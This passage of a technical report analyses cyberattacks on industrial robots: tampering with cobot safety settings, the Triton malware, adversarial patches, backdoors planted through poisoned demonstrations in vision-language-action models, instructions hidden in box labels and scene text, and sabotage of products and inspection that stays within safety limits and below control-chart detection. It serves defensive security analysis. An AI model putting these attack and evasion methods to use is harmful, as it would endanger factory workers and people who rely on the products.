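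Ordinary network commands could not change the safety settings, so the attacker had to take over the controller's operating system. After that, the safety password, which integrators set to keep users away from these settings, gave no protection.

The robot also calculated a checksum, a short number that should change when the settings change. Integrators often write it on the machine to help them spot later changes. IOActive found that an attacker could alter the settings and still produce the same number. A simple checksum catches accidental corruption well, but rejecting deliberate changes requires a cryptographic signature that an attacker cannot forge.

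IOActive ran this demonstration on the manufacturer's simulator, using control software from a real robot. The result is good evidence that the software would accept the altered settings, but weaker evidence of how a physical robot's safety electronics would respond. IOActive also cites a study by the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal as showing that even a slow-moving UR5 can fracture a skull.

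The researchers had told the companies about the flaws in January 2017. Rethink Robotics, another cobot maker, appeared to have fixed its products the following month, though the researchers did not test the new versions. Universal Robots had not released a fix by August, when the details became public. A manager at the company told Dark Reading that it was aware of the report and pointed to its products' safety certification. This was a weak answer because Quarta and colleagues had found that none of the robot safety standards then in force explicitly accounted for cyberattacks.

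In 2018 Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues still saw no apparent action from Universal Robots. Dodds's *Cobots vs. Hackers* (2026) reports that, for its earlier generations of robots, the company now recommends a separate network segment, a hardware firewall and restricted access to the pendant and USB ports. These measures make an old robot harder to reach but leave any unpatched flaws in place.

### Later findings on robot programs, ROS and network traffic

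*Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, a follow-up to the ABB study, looks beyond the controller and examines robots as part of a typical factory network. It describes many industrial devices as legacy systems that owners cannot quickly replace and whose designers trusted every component and network connection.

Task programs can contain security flaws of their own. In 2020 researchers from Trend Micro and Politecnico di Milano examined the programming languages of eight leading robot makers. Many of these languages let a program read files or accept data over the network. If a program accepts a position from another computer without checking it, an attacker can send the arm somewhere its programmer never intended, though an intact safety controller still applies its limits. The researchers found insecure code of this general kind in publicly available programs.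 An update from the robot's manufacturer won't fix such a program, because the integrator or the factory wrote it.

ROS, the Robot Operating System, is free software that connects a robot's sensors, planning software and motors. The original version let any program that could reach the ROS network read sensor data and send commands without logging in. In 2018, researchers at Brown University scanned the internet for exposed ROS systems. With the owners' consent, they viewed camera images from a research robot at a US university and moved it. In a factory, ROS usually sends motion commands to the manufacturer's own controller, which still applies its safety limits. Support for the original version ended in 2025. Its successor, ROS 2, offers authentication and encryption, but developers have to switch them on.

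An attacker can also learn what a robot is doing from its network traffic, without taking control of it. Dodds describes a study in which University of Waterloo researchers identified the actions of a Kinova Gen3 arm with 97% accuracy from encrypted traffic alone. Martin Olesen, who heads software product management at Universal Robots, replied that the researchers chose from a short list of known movements, whereas a production cell runs many overlapping steps with different parts. His objection is reasonable, and the result concerns trade secrets more than injuries.

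Counts of flaws are harder to interpret. Alias Robotics, a firm that sells security testing, advertises more than 80 vulnerabilities in the firmware of Universal Robots' three older arms and about 25 in an ABB IRC5 Compact controller. These totals do not show how many of the flaws could affect a safety function.

### The 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5

On 11 May 2026 Universal Robots disclosed a critical flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that operates many of its cobots. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in (Universal Robots, *CVE-2026-8153*, 2026). It affects every version before 5.25.1, which contains the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its own advisory, *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), on 14 May.

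The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, based on how easily an attacker could get in and how much control of the computer they would gain. The score does not measure the chance that the robot injures someone.

An attack works only if the robot's Dashboard Server, a service for remote control, is on and the attacker can reach it over the network. Universal Robots says that company firewalls normally block direct access from the internet. An attacker already inside the plant is a more realistic threat. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who discovered the flaw, warns in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have no internal barriers. Without them, the attacker could move from one cobot to a whole fleet.

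Universal Robots and CISA do not say whether the flaw affects the separately rated safety controller. Mens says control of a single cobot "may pose hazards to humans". Olesen, speaking to Dodds about cobots in general, says independent safety functions maintain protective stops and limits on speed and force even if an attacker compromises the main controller. He thinks fears that hackers will make cobots strike workers are unwarranted today.

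Olesen's conclusion goes too far even if he is right about the safety functions, because an arm that stays within its limits can still injure someone by hitting them in the face or dropping its load. His claim also depends on whether an attacker who controls the operating system can change the settings that the safety functions use. IOActive reported that this was possible on an older generation of the company's software, but neither advisory establishes whether it is possible on PolyScope 5.

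IOActive's 2017 attack also used the Dashboard Server, but through a different weakness. Owners who can't update immediately can switch the server off if they don't need it, or restrict which computers can connect to it. Universal Robots recommends both, along with a firewall between the robot and the business network.

When they published their advisories, Universal Robots and CISA knew of no public exploitation of the flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), a database entry last updated on 31 May, says attackers had used it, but the entry's description names no victim and describes no attack. On 30 October the vulnerability tracker OffSeq still listed no evidence of exploitation and no public exploit code in the main collections it checks. The claim therefore looks doubtful, though these records would not include an unreported attack.

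Universal Robots has changed its approach to security since 2017. Its *Data security and customer resilience* reports that the company holds a certificate for secure development under IEC 62443-4-1. The certificate covers how the company builds software and does not guarantee that any one release is free of flaws. According to Olesen, the company aims for its newer platform, PolyScope X, to meet security level 1 of IEC 62443-4-2, the lowest of the four levels, by 2027.

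### Triton and attacks on safety controllers

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia attacked the plant's safety controllers with malware now called Triton. The controllers, Triconex units from Schneider Electric, shut the process down when conditions such as pressure become dangerous. The intruders reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to alter the code running on them.

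The attempt failed and was exposed when the controllers shut the process down. According to the security firm FireEye, which made the case public that December, the shutdown happened because a comparison between the controllers' redundant processors found a mismatch. FireEye thought the attackers had probably triggered it by accident.

The controllers also had a physical key switch that could have blocked the reprogramming, but the plant had left it in the position that permits changes. A wired key switch offers strong protection against a remote attacker only when it is set to block changes. Schneider Electric advised owners to turn the key back during normal operation.

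Triton showed that a capable attacker will target a safety controller. The US Justice Department later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack. Few factories that use cobots are likely to face an attacker with such resources. A chemical plant is also a more attractive target for sabotage than a cobot cell with one or two workers, because an explosion or toxic gas release could harm many people at once.

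In other respects a robot cell is easier to attack. A process plant normally has separate controllers and engineering tools for safety and production, whereas in a robot cell the two controllers often share a cabinet. Disabling the safety functions can also cause harm sooner in a cobot cell. A plant's safety controllers may not have to act for years, so disabling them injures no one until the process itself goes wrong. A cobot cell's safety functions act whenever someone comes close, so if an attacker disables them, the next worker to reach in may get hurt even if nothing else fails. Workers might also notice sooner that something is wrong, because they see every day how the arm slows down around them.

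### What the incident record contains

None of the studies, advisories and news reports discussed here describes a confirmed injury caused by a cyberattack on a factory robot. In August 2017, the IOActive researchers knew of no real-world attack on any robot.

Dodds cites an IBM index that has ranked manufacturing as the world's most attacked industry for five years in a row. Olesen lists stolen credentials, known but unpatched flaws, ransomware and phishing as the main methods in public reports. Criminals who want a ransom can profit from stopping production and have little reason to injure anyone. Attacks outside robotics have also had physical consequences. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 case at a German steel mill, where the operators could not shut down a blast furnace.

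Industrial robots injure and kill people, but most of these cases are officially recorded as accidents. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues cite US workplace-safety data showing at least 33 deaths and injuries over about 30 years, and a 2013 publication that puts robot accidents in Germany alone at more than 100 a year. These figures differ so much that they almost certainly count different kinds of event, and the people who compiled them were not looking for cyberattacks.

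An investigator who suspects an attack might find little evidence of it. Quarta and colleagues found that in many cases employees were not accountable for changes to a robot's program code. An intruder with full control of a robot may also be able to delete its logs. Universal Robots plans to have audit logging in PolyScope X by 2027, and the laws covered later in this report add logging duties. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep an attack quiet. When CISA reports no known exploitation, it means nobody has told the agency of any.

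Suppose investigators would recognise only one in ten injuries caused by an attack, and would recognise or miss each case independently. The chance that they missed every case would be 59% (0.9⁵) if five such injuries had happened, and about 0.5% if 50 had. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but on these assumptions the absence of recorded injuries is compatible with a handful of hidden cases and makes dozens unlikely.

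## What new weaknesses do learned components bring?

The researchers who attacked robot controllers changed things that an engineer could in principle find, such as a program, a stored limit or the picture on a pendant. A learned component can do the wrong thing even when its code, checksum and access controls are all in order. Its behaviour comes from weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Nobody can tell from these numbers what the robot will do when its camera captures something new.

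*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats a vision-language-action model as a function that returns seven numbers for each camera image and written instruction. Three set how the gripper moves, three set how it turns, and one sets whether it opens or closes. The arm makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

An attacker can change the seven numbers through the image, the instruction, the training examples or the file that holds the weights. A checksum can reveal changes only to the file, and only if someone recorded it before the tampering. A firewall does not stop a misleading object on the bench from changing the numbers.

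### Altered images and printed patches

A neural network can react strongly to changes in an image that a person would barely notice. The usual description of such an attack is short:

x̂ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows, small enough that the two images look alike. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes shift its output the most. An attacker without a copy has to use a substitute model for the calculation, and the resulting changes may not work on the real one. A printed patch works on the same principle, but the change is visible and covers only part of the camera's view. The same kind of attack on an inspection camera can let defective parts leave the factory.

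Most of this research counts an attack as successful if the robot fails its task. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts only breaches of safety rules drawn from ISO/TS 15066. The rules required dangerous tools to stay a set distance from people, limited the speed of the arm and its load, and barred the arm from touching forbidden objects. The team attacked two learned motion policies, ACT and Baku, on a simulated arm in nine tasks such as cutting an apple and pouring wine, with 20 test runs per task. Averaged over the tasks, ACT broke a rule in 50% of runs and Baku in 66%. These averages are calculated from the paper's task-by-task results, which don't agree with the category averages in its introduction, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

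The paper gives no violation rate for unaltered images. The closest baseline is a test in which the researchers pushed ACT in random directions, which produced a violation in 10% of runs. The rate was also 10% when they calculated the changes on a substitute model instead of ACT itself. In these tests, an attacker without access to the model did no better than one pushing at random, although tests this small could easily miss a modest difference.

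Huang and colleagues altered the images after the camera had captured them. A real attacker would need access to the camera, the computer or the link between them, which is easiest to imagine where a robot sends its images to a cloud server. The attacker could also block the images, but a subtle change is harder to notice. ACT's path under attack almost overlapped its normal path. In one task with Baku, altering only about every third image was enough for the attack to work every time.

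The team also tried the attack on a UR3, one of the cobots in IOActive's study. They trained ACT on real recordings, applied the attack to those recordings and replayed the resulting movements on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed a knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. With only ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Because the movements were replayed, the policy also couldn't correct itself when the next image arrived. The team did not test any defences.

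Li and colleagues compared several kinds of attack on three open-source vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks.

| Average result in simulation | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed with no attack present (copies that contain a hidden trigger) | 12% | 39% | 25% |
| Tasks failed with a patch in view | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Arm frozen by an altered image | 95% | 73% | 60% |
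| Arm frozen by text added to the instruction | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| Attacker's chosen sequence carried out when the trigger appears | 75% | 52% | 48% |

π0-fast failed a quarter of its tasks with a patch in view, but copies of it failed just as often with nothing unusual in view. The comparison is rough, because those copies had been through extra training for the trigger test. Still, the patch may have done nothing at all to π0-fast, whereas its effect on OpenVLA is unmistakable. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a failure may come from the attack or from the model's own limits.

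The hardware result has the same problem. On a real Franka arm, π0-fast failed 42.5% of its tasks with the printed patch in view, but the paper does not report that model's failure rate without the patch. A copy with a hidden trigger failed 40% of ordinary tasks, and a difference of 2.5 percentage points is well within chance for hardware tests totaling 200 trials.

Freezing the arm is a clearer success for the attacker. It stops production but may not hurt anyone, and Huang and colleagues also note that a stalled robot is not necessarily a safety violation.

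Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to how each one encodes its movements. OpenVLA sorts each of the seven numbers into one of 256 steps, and this simple scheme seems easier to disturb. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute Baku's greater sensitivity to how it scales its movements. An integrator choosing between models would probably not see either detail as a security feature.

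An attacker may not always need to know such details. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes patches that require no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or of the arm. In LIBERO, the patches substantially raised the failure rates of several models, and a defence proposed in the paper reduced the damage. If the patches also work on real robots, keeping a model secret protects it less than the ACT result suggests.

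### Hiding a person from a detector

If the integrator relies on a learned detector to measure how close people are, misleading the detector disables a safety function. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a pattern that made a person detector miss whoever was holding it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) addresses the same kind of attack when cameras see the person wearing the pattern from many angles and distances. In its threat model, the attacker has complete knowledge of one detector and expects the pattern to work on others too.

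In both studies, the attacker carries the pattern to avoid being seen. A worker beside a robot would want to be seen, so a pattern elsewhere in the scene is the more relevant threat to a robot cell. Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues tested such a pattern for automated driving in *Adversarial Background*. In simulation, it cut a common detector's recall (the share of people present that it finds) by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points with a leading defence switched on. Even with that defence, a detector that normally found 90 people in 100 would find 55.

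A detector can also report a person in the wrong place. The bracket arm in the earlier example needed a gap of 1.4 m. If the detector places the worker half a metre too far away, the controller accepts a true gap of 0.9 m. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition* (2026) describes a related attack on software that estimates the position of a person's joints in an image. The attacker sees only the software's output, not its weights, and shifts the estimated pose over successive video frames. The paper also covers the effect on software that recognises what a person is doing, which a robot might use to anticipate a worker's next move.

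None of these tests placed the detector beside a robot. A pattern that misleads a camera has no comparable effect on a laser scanner, which only measures distance. For cells that do use cameras, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) proposes a system that calculates the uncertainty in its estimate of a person's pose and flags inputs unlike its training data. These checks should catch many crude patterns. But an attacker who knows about them can look for images that pass, so the system needs testing against deliberate attacks as well as bad lighting. A later section covers whether safety standards would accept a learned detector.

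### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Learned policies copy demonstrations, which may come from the robot maker, a public dataset or the integrator's own technicians. Someone who can add demonstrations to the training data can give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Training reduces the model's total error across ordinary and poisoned examples, so the model learns both. The model then passes acceptance tests because they don't include the trigger.

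One of the backdoors that Li and colleagues tested on the real arm made the gripper open on the way and drop what it was carrying, and it worked in 20% of trials. They also tried a harder attack, making the robot carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. The trigger combined an object in view with a word in the instruction. When poisoned demonstrations made up 4% of the training data, OpenVLA carried out the chosen sequence in 75% of simulated runs with the trigger. At 2%, it did so in 61%.

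On the Franka arm, the backdoor worked in 50% of trials, and the robot completed 60% of ordinary tasks when the trigger was absent. The chosen sequences were harmless, moving a piece of fried chicken to a plate or into a bin, but this is much stronger evidence than the patch result. The robot's real task was to put a cup on a plate, and a clumsy model would not move the chicken to the attacker's chosen spot by accident half the time.

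The team tried several simple defences on the simulated OpenVLA. Neither adding noise to the images nor scrambling parts of the instruction made a difference. A second language model that screened instructions for triggers lowered the attacker's success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence in front of every instruction stopped the backdoor but also made the robot fail all its ordinary tasks.

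### Tampered model files and updates

An attacker who can replace or edit a model's weights file can change the robot's behavior without poisoning demonstrations or using a misleading object. Few integrators can afford to train a large model from scratch, so they will usually download one and adapt it. *From bits to atoms* points out that update channels can connect a fleet of robots to one shared model. A single bad update could then reach every robot that installs it.

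When a supplier updates an ordinary task program, an engineer can compare the old and new versions line by line. Legitimate retraining can change most of a model's weights, so the same comparison reveals almost nothing. A cryptographic signature proves that the file has not changed since it left the supplier, but not that the training data were clean.

Experiments on this kind of attack are scarce. Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models all worked through training data rather than direct changes to the weights. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, lists a study of bit-flip attacks, which change individual bits in a stored model. According to that study's title, a model's vulnerability depends on how it decodes its actions. Faulty memory also flips bits, so this kind of damage can be accidental.

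### Instructions hidden in text and scenes

A language-driven planner takes instructions in words, but it also reads words from people who have no authority to instruct it. A supervisor's request and a comment in a production order both reach it as text, as does the label on a delivery box if the planner also reads camera images. The text itself doesn't show which parts carry authority. If the planner reads "skip the inspection step" on the label, it may treat that as part of its job.

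Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that an attacker could craft a scene or an instruction that leads a vision-language-action model to act dangerously, and that defences covering only language or only vision would not account for this. They present the attack as a possibility rather than a test result. They also cite experiments on "jailbreaking", in which someone words a request so that a model ignores its safety rules, but those cover a simpler case because the attacker is the person giving the orders.

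Filtering the wording of instructions helps only partly. *From bits to atoms* notes that an instruction with no harmful language can still cause a hazardous movement. For example, a robot following the instruction "Put the bracket at the left end of the bench" could injure someone who is leaning there.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that checks the robot's actions instead. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to control a small desktop arm and set up two hazardous tasks, swinging a knife and throwing a wooden block down from a height. The guardrail stopped the arm both times, but only after the arm had picked up the knife or the block. Two demonstrations can't establish how well the guardrail would work against an instruction designed to evade it.

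### What a safety controller would have changed

The hardware tests by Huang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues show that a model can choose a useless or dangerous movement. Neither group describes a rated safety controller acting in those tests, so the results do not show that the movement would have injured anyone in a properly built cell.

In the bracket cell, the laser scanner would stop the arm before the knife reached the worker, regardless of what the model detected. Power and force limiting would help much less, because its limits are set for blunt contact.

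If the integrator has replaced the scanner with a learned detector, an attacker could mislead both the model that moves the arm and the one that is supposed to stop it. If the two models share a camera, a single altered video feed might mislead both.

### Honest errors and induced errors

Learned components also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. These accidental errors differ from induced errors, in which someone chose the input, training data or model file to make the model fail. In both cases the model works the same way, and its weights turn an image into the wrong movement.

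*RedVLA* (2026) reports an experiment that is relevant to both security and safety. The researchers ran two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, on real Franka arms with three simple tasks, such as picking up a carrot and placing it on a bowl. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then laid a knife on the target object and placed cups in the arm's way, without altering the models' input images or weights. In more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task, the robot picked up the knife or knocked over the cups. A saboteur could arrange such a scene, but a worker could also create one by accident by leaving a knife in the wrong place.

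After either kind of error, the bracket cell's log would probably contain a valid command, a normal movement and no fault code. *From bits to atoms* gives a similar example, in which a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in a laser-based sensor. Counting failures may not reveal an attack either. If a policy fails on 10% of 1,000 picks a day, chance alone would typically move the daily total about ten either side of 100, so five induced failures a day would go unnoticed.

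Besides an ordinary event log, an investigator therefore needs stored images and a record of which model file was running. The record can reveal a swapped file. The investigator can search the images for an odd object and run the same scene through a trusted copy of the model. If the trusted copy behaves correctly, the installed file is suspect. If both fail, the cause lies in the image or in the training that the copies share, and the investigator still cannot tell whether someone caused the failure deliberately. The system has to store both the images the camera captured and those the model received, because an attacker may have altered them in between.

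Failures that cluster around one object or phrase may point to a trigger. Honest weaknesses cluster too, though, for example around shiny parts.

The log may also be false. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) describes a method that checks the robot's own measurements against an independent camera's estimate of how the arm is moving. In tests on one robot family and one task, the method detected a simulated attacker replaying old measurements to hide a deviation of 2 to 5 mm at the tool. It would not detect a misled model, because the arm goes where the model sends it and the camera's estimate matches the robot's measurements.

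The difference between an accidental error and one induced by an attacker matters when someone has to decide whether the cell is safe to restart. Engineers can estimate through testing how often accidental errors happen, and can make them rarer by retraining the model. But an attacker can wait to induce an error until somebody's hand is on the bench, so if the error was induced, a low failure rate in testing is weak evidence that the cell is safe.

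### How close these models are to the factory floor

A robotic foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks and machines. Vision-language-action models are a prominent kind. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, judged 324 of these models against 149 criteria for industrial readiness. The highest-rated model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12% of the criteria. OpenVLA met 7%, and none of those on safety and compliance.

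Of the 324 models, 3.4% met at least one criterion on safety and compliance, and 5.2% met at least one on working with people. Only one model met the criterion for reacting to hazards in real time, although about 81% of the papers contained something relevant to it.

These scores probably understate what the models could do in a finished cell. They depend on what each paper documents, so developers got no credit for anything their paper left out. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, using conservative rules that the team checked against expert opinion. Some criteria concern the surrounding system, and an integrator could meet part of them by adding other equipment. But even if every score doubled, the best model would meet only about a quarter of the criteria.

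Most of the risk from vision-language-action models beside factory workers therefore still lies ahead. The risk from learned components that find and inspect parts using cameras is already present, because factories use them today. Person detection falls in between. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that works on safe AI, reports that factories have relied on fences, light barriers and slowdowns, and that AI-based detection meets scepticism because of possible false detections.

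At least one factory has run a learned monitor near its workers. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a neural network estimates how much of the space around the workstation is obstructed. The arm stops if the estimate for the working area exceeds 0.1%, and slows down if only the estimate for the surrounding zone does. That zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. The paper describes the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

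Risks that are still prospective could become real quickly. Kube and colleagues found that publications on robotic foundation models rose most steeply in 2025, while the models' developers consistently paid little attention to safety.

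## How can a compromised robot spoil products without tripping a safety stop?

A safety function checks whether measurements such as the arm's speed, its contact force and its distance from the nearest person are within stored limits. These measurements don't show whether the product is good. If a robot places a weld 1 mm off target, it moves at the same speed and keeps the same distance from the worker as it would for a good weld. If it under-tightens a screw, it applies less torque than usual, which takes it further from any force limit.

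Raising the performance level from d to e wouldn't protect the products. The speed limit would fail less often, but it would still only limit speed. An attacker can therefore spoil products without tampering with the safety controller.

### Altered settings, programs and design files

A robot's calibration data link the readings from its joint sensors to the arm's real position. If someone alters the calibration so that the base joint is off by 0.1 degrees, a tool 600 mm from that joint ends up about 1 mm from its target (600 × tan 0.1°). The controller calculates the tool's position from the same false calibration, so it reports the tool as exactly on target. Altered control parameters can do similar damage, as Quarta and colleagues showed when they shifted an ABB arm's path by less than 2 mm.

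Changing one number in a robot's program, such as the tightening torque for a screw, can spoil the product. Engineers estimate a screw's clamping force as F = T ÷ (K × d), where T is the tightening torque, d is the screw's diameter and K is a friction factor, often about 0.2. With that value of K, tightening an 8 mm screw to 20 newton-metres gives a clamping force of 12,500 newtons. Lowering the torque to 15 newton-metres reduces the force to about 9,400 newtons, but the screw looks the same from outside.

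Engineers can find changes to a robot's program by comparing it with an approved copy. Calibration is harder to check because each arm has its own values, so the factory needs a trusted record of them for every robot.

The best-known demonstration of sabotage through a file involves a 3D printer rather than a robot arm. In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) took over a PC connected to a desktop printer and altered the design file for a drone's replacement propeller. The printer itself worked normally, but the altered design had internal gaps of about 0.1 mm that were invisible from outside.

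In the laboratory, a propeller made from the original file ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke at 10,457 after about ten seconds. The team then flew the drone with one sabotaged propeller and three normal ones. The sabotaged propeller survived three rapid climbs and broke during the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the test, so a short test flight would not have revealed the defect. The drone crashed, destroying the camera and one motor.

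Besides getting access to the file, the researchers had to print and test a series of altered designs, because a finished propeller still ran at full speed after they drilled holes in it. They also assumed that the victim was a home user who checked the part only by eye. Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work on industrial printers that make metal parts, but they did not test this. They also note that manufacturers usually give finished functional parts a non-destructive test, such as an ultrasonic scan. The 2017 version of *dr0wned* adds that a worm could spread the sabotage to similar design files on other computers.

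### Learned policies that do the wrong job

A learned policy has no lines of code that an engineer could compare with an approved copy. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested hidden triggers on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026). The arms learned to sort screws by colour and to place items on a tray. The researchers altered five demonstrations, 10% of the training set, so that the arm would drop a particular item whenever a certain everyday object was in view.

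The attack kept the altered movements within the arms' limits on joints, torque and force, because exceeding them could have caused a protective stop. With the trigger present, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 runs. Without it, the arms completed the task in 37 of 40 runs, so they would probably have passed an ordinary acceptance test. The paper gives no results for a policy trained only on clean data, so the poisoning may still have reduced accuracy somewhat.

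Further training on clean demonstrations barely helped. In the sorting task, the attack still worked in three or four of every five runs, and the arm never completed the task correctly. Filtering suspicious objects out of the background of the camera image worked much better. The paper reports one successful attack in five runs with the filter, but also five correct results in five. Both figures can describe the same five runs only if the arm recovered from a drop.

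On a small computer suited to a factory cell, the filter cut output from 32 to 29 cycles in ten minutes. On a more powerful one, output rose from 31 to 32, so some of the difference may be normal variation. The filter changes only the background, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around it by placing the trigger on an object involved in the task or on the arm itself.

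A seal that sits slightly off-centre is harder to notice than a dropped screw, and an attacker might try to introduce that error gradually over several model updates. Zhang and colleagues did not test gradual drift. A policy that succeeds in about nine runs out of ten may also be too imprecise for an attacker to shift its movements by a fraction of a millimetre.

### Inspection models that pass bad parts

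Camera inspection should catch many of these errors. Factories have few pictures of defects, so many systems learn what good parts look like and flag images that differ too much. Researchers score these systems by AUROC, the probability that a system gives a random defective part a higher anomaly score than a random good one. A perfect system scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

An attacker who can alter the images can push the score far below 50%, so that the system rates defective items as more normal than good ones. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that a strong attack reduced the score of PatchCore, a common method, to between 1% and 4%. Those results come from general image collections, such as everyday photographs and handwritten digits, not from factory parts.

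Results for manufactured items vary more. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that scores fell from 100% to about 71% for metal nuts and from 98% to 58% for pills. Scores for carpet, grid and leather stayed above 98%, but most robot cells handle objects more like the nuts than these textured surfaces.

Inspection can also fail without a carefully designed attack. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) covers systems that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. When the researchers dimmed some test images and zoomed out on others, the scores of two of the strongest systems dropped, one from 97.7% to 68.1% and the other from 96.4% to 62.3%. In the bracket cell, the robot holds the finished part in front of the camera, so an altered or badly written program could produce the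 same zoom-out effect by making the robot hold the part too far away.

These lower scores may reflect false rejects as well as missed defects. Both systems measure how far an image is from pictures of good parts, so a dimmed picture of a good part may look suspicious too. If false rejects surged, someone might loosen the threshold to keep the line moving, and bad parts would then get through. The weakness looks fixable, since a system that the researchers trained on artificial defects scored 94.9% on normal images and 94.1% under the altered conditions.

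Poisoned training data could cause a failure that is harder to notice. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) calls poisoning the most concerning machine-learning security risk to industry. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes backdoors that hide real faults from detection, so the faults can spread. As with robot policies, ordinary tests would not reveal a backdoor's trigger.

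### Attacks on production and inspection together

Suppose a line makes 1,000 parts a day and 1% of them are defective. Inspection catches 95% of the defects and never rejects a good part. An attacker could raise the defect rate to 10%, cut the share of defects that inspection catches to 10%, or do both.

| Attack | Defective parts per day | Rejected | Shipped to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
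| Production only | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Inspection only | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The number of bad parts shipped is the number of defective parts made multiplied by the share that inspection misses. Attacking production alone multiplies the number shipped by 10, attacking inspection alone multiplies it by 18, and attacking both multiplies it by 180.

On its own, one attack also raises the number of rejects tenfold, and the other cuts it almost to zero. A supervisor would probably notice the rise but might mistake the fall for better quality. When both attacks run together, the number of rejects stays about the same. A real attacker would struggle to balance the two so closely, but even a rough balance would make the change less obvious.

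### How long a control chart takes to reveal a small shift

Many factories also measure a sample of their parts and plot the results on a control chart. The standard version, the Shewhart chart, has a centre line at the normal average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation.

Suppose a robot tightens the 8 mm screw to an average of 20 newton-metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The limits are then 18.8 and 21.2. If sabotage cut the torque to 15, the next measurement would almost certainly fall outside them.

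A cut of one standard deviation, to 19.6, is much harder to detect. The lower limit is now two standard deviations from the average, so each measurement has about a 2.28% chance of falling outside the limits. The average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.0228, or about 44 samples. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a guide to a statistics program, gives 43.89. With no change, the same chart gives a false alarm every 370 samples on average.

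If the factory measures one screw in every 50, the robot tightens about 2,200 screws (44 samples × 50) before the chart shows a problem. At 120 screws an hour, that takes just over 18 hours. There is a 10% chance that the first warning takes more than 100 samples, or 5,000 screws.

Most of those screws would still be acceptable. If the permitted range is also 18.8 to 21.2, about 50 of the 2,200 would be outside it, compared with about six in normal production. But the factory wouldn't know which 50, so it would have to treat all 2,200 as suspect.

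Other charts reveal the shift sooner. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations over time, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. According to the statistics-software company JMP, it takes an average of 10.4 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation. SigmaXL gives figures for measuring parts in groups of four, and for adding seven rules for spotting suspicious patterns within the limits. In every row of this table, the factory measures 2% of its output.

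| Method | Average wait | Parts made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chart, single parts | 44 samples | 2,200 |
| Standard chart, groups of four | 6.3 groups | 1,260 |
| CUSUM chart | 10.4 samples | 520 |
| Standard chart with all eight rules | 9.7 samples | 485 |

The extra rules raise the false alarm rate to more than four times its usual level. People who investigate false alarms week after week may stop taking alarms seriously.

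All these figures assume that the shift starts suddenly and affects every part. A hidden trigger might spoil only one part in 1,000. If the factory measures one part in 50, the robot will on average have made 50 bad parts by the time someone measures one of them. And if an attacker can falsify the measurements, the chart may never show the problem.

### From a defective part to an injury

A defective part may injure someone far from the factory, and the integrator's assessment of the robot cell does not cover that person. A loose bolt on a car's brake caliper can pass the final inspection and come out after months of vibration. A poor weld in a battery pack has higher electrical resistance and heats up under load. Damage inside a battery cell can cause a short circuit and a fire. Zhang and colleagues mention a robot that inserts a battery the wrong way round, which it can do without exceeding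 any physical limit.

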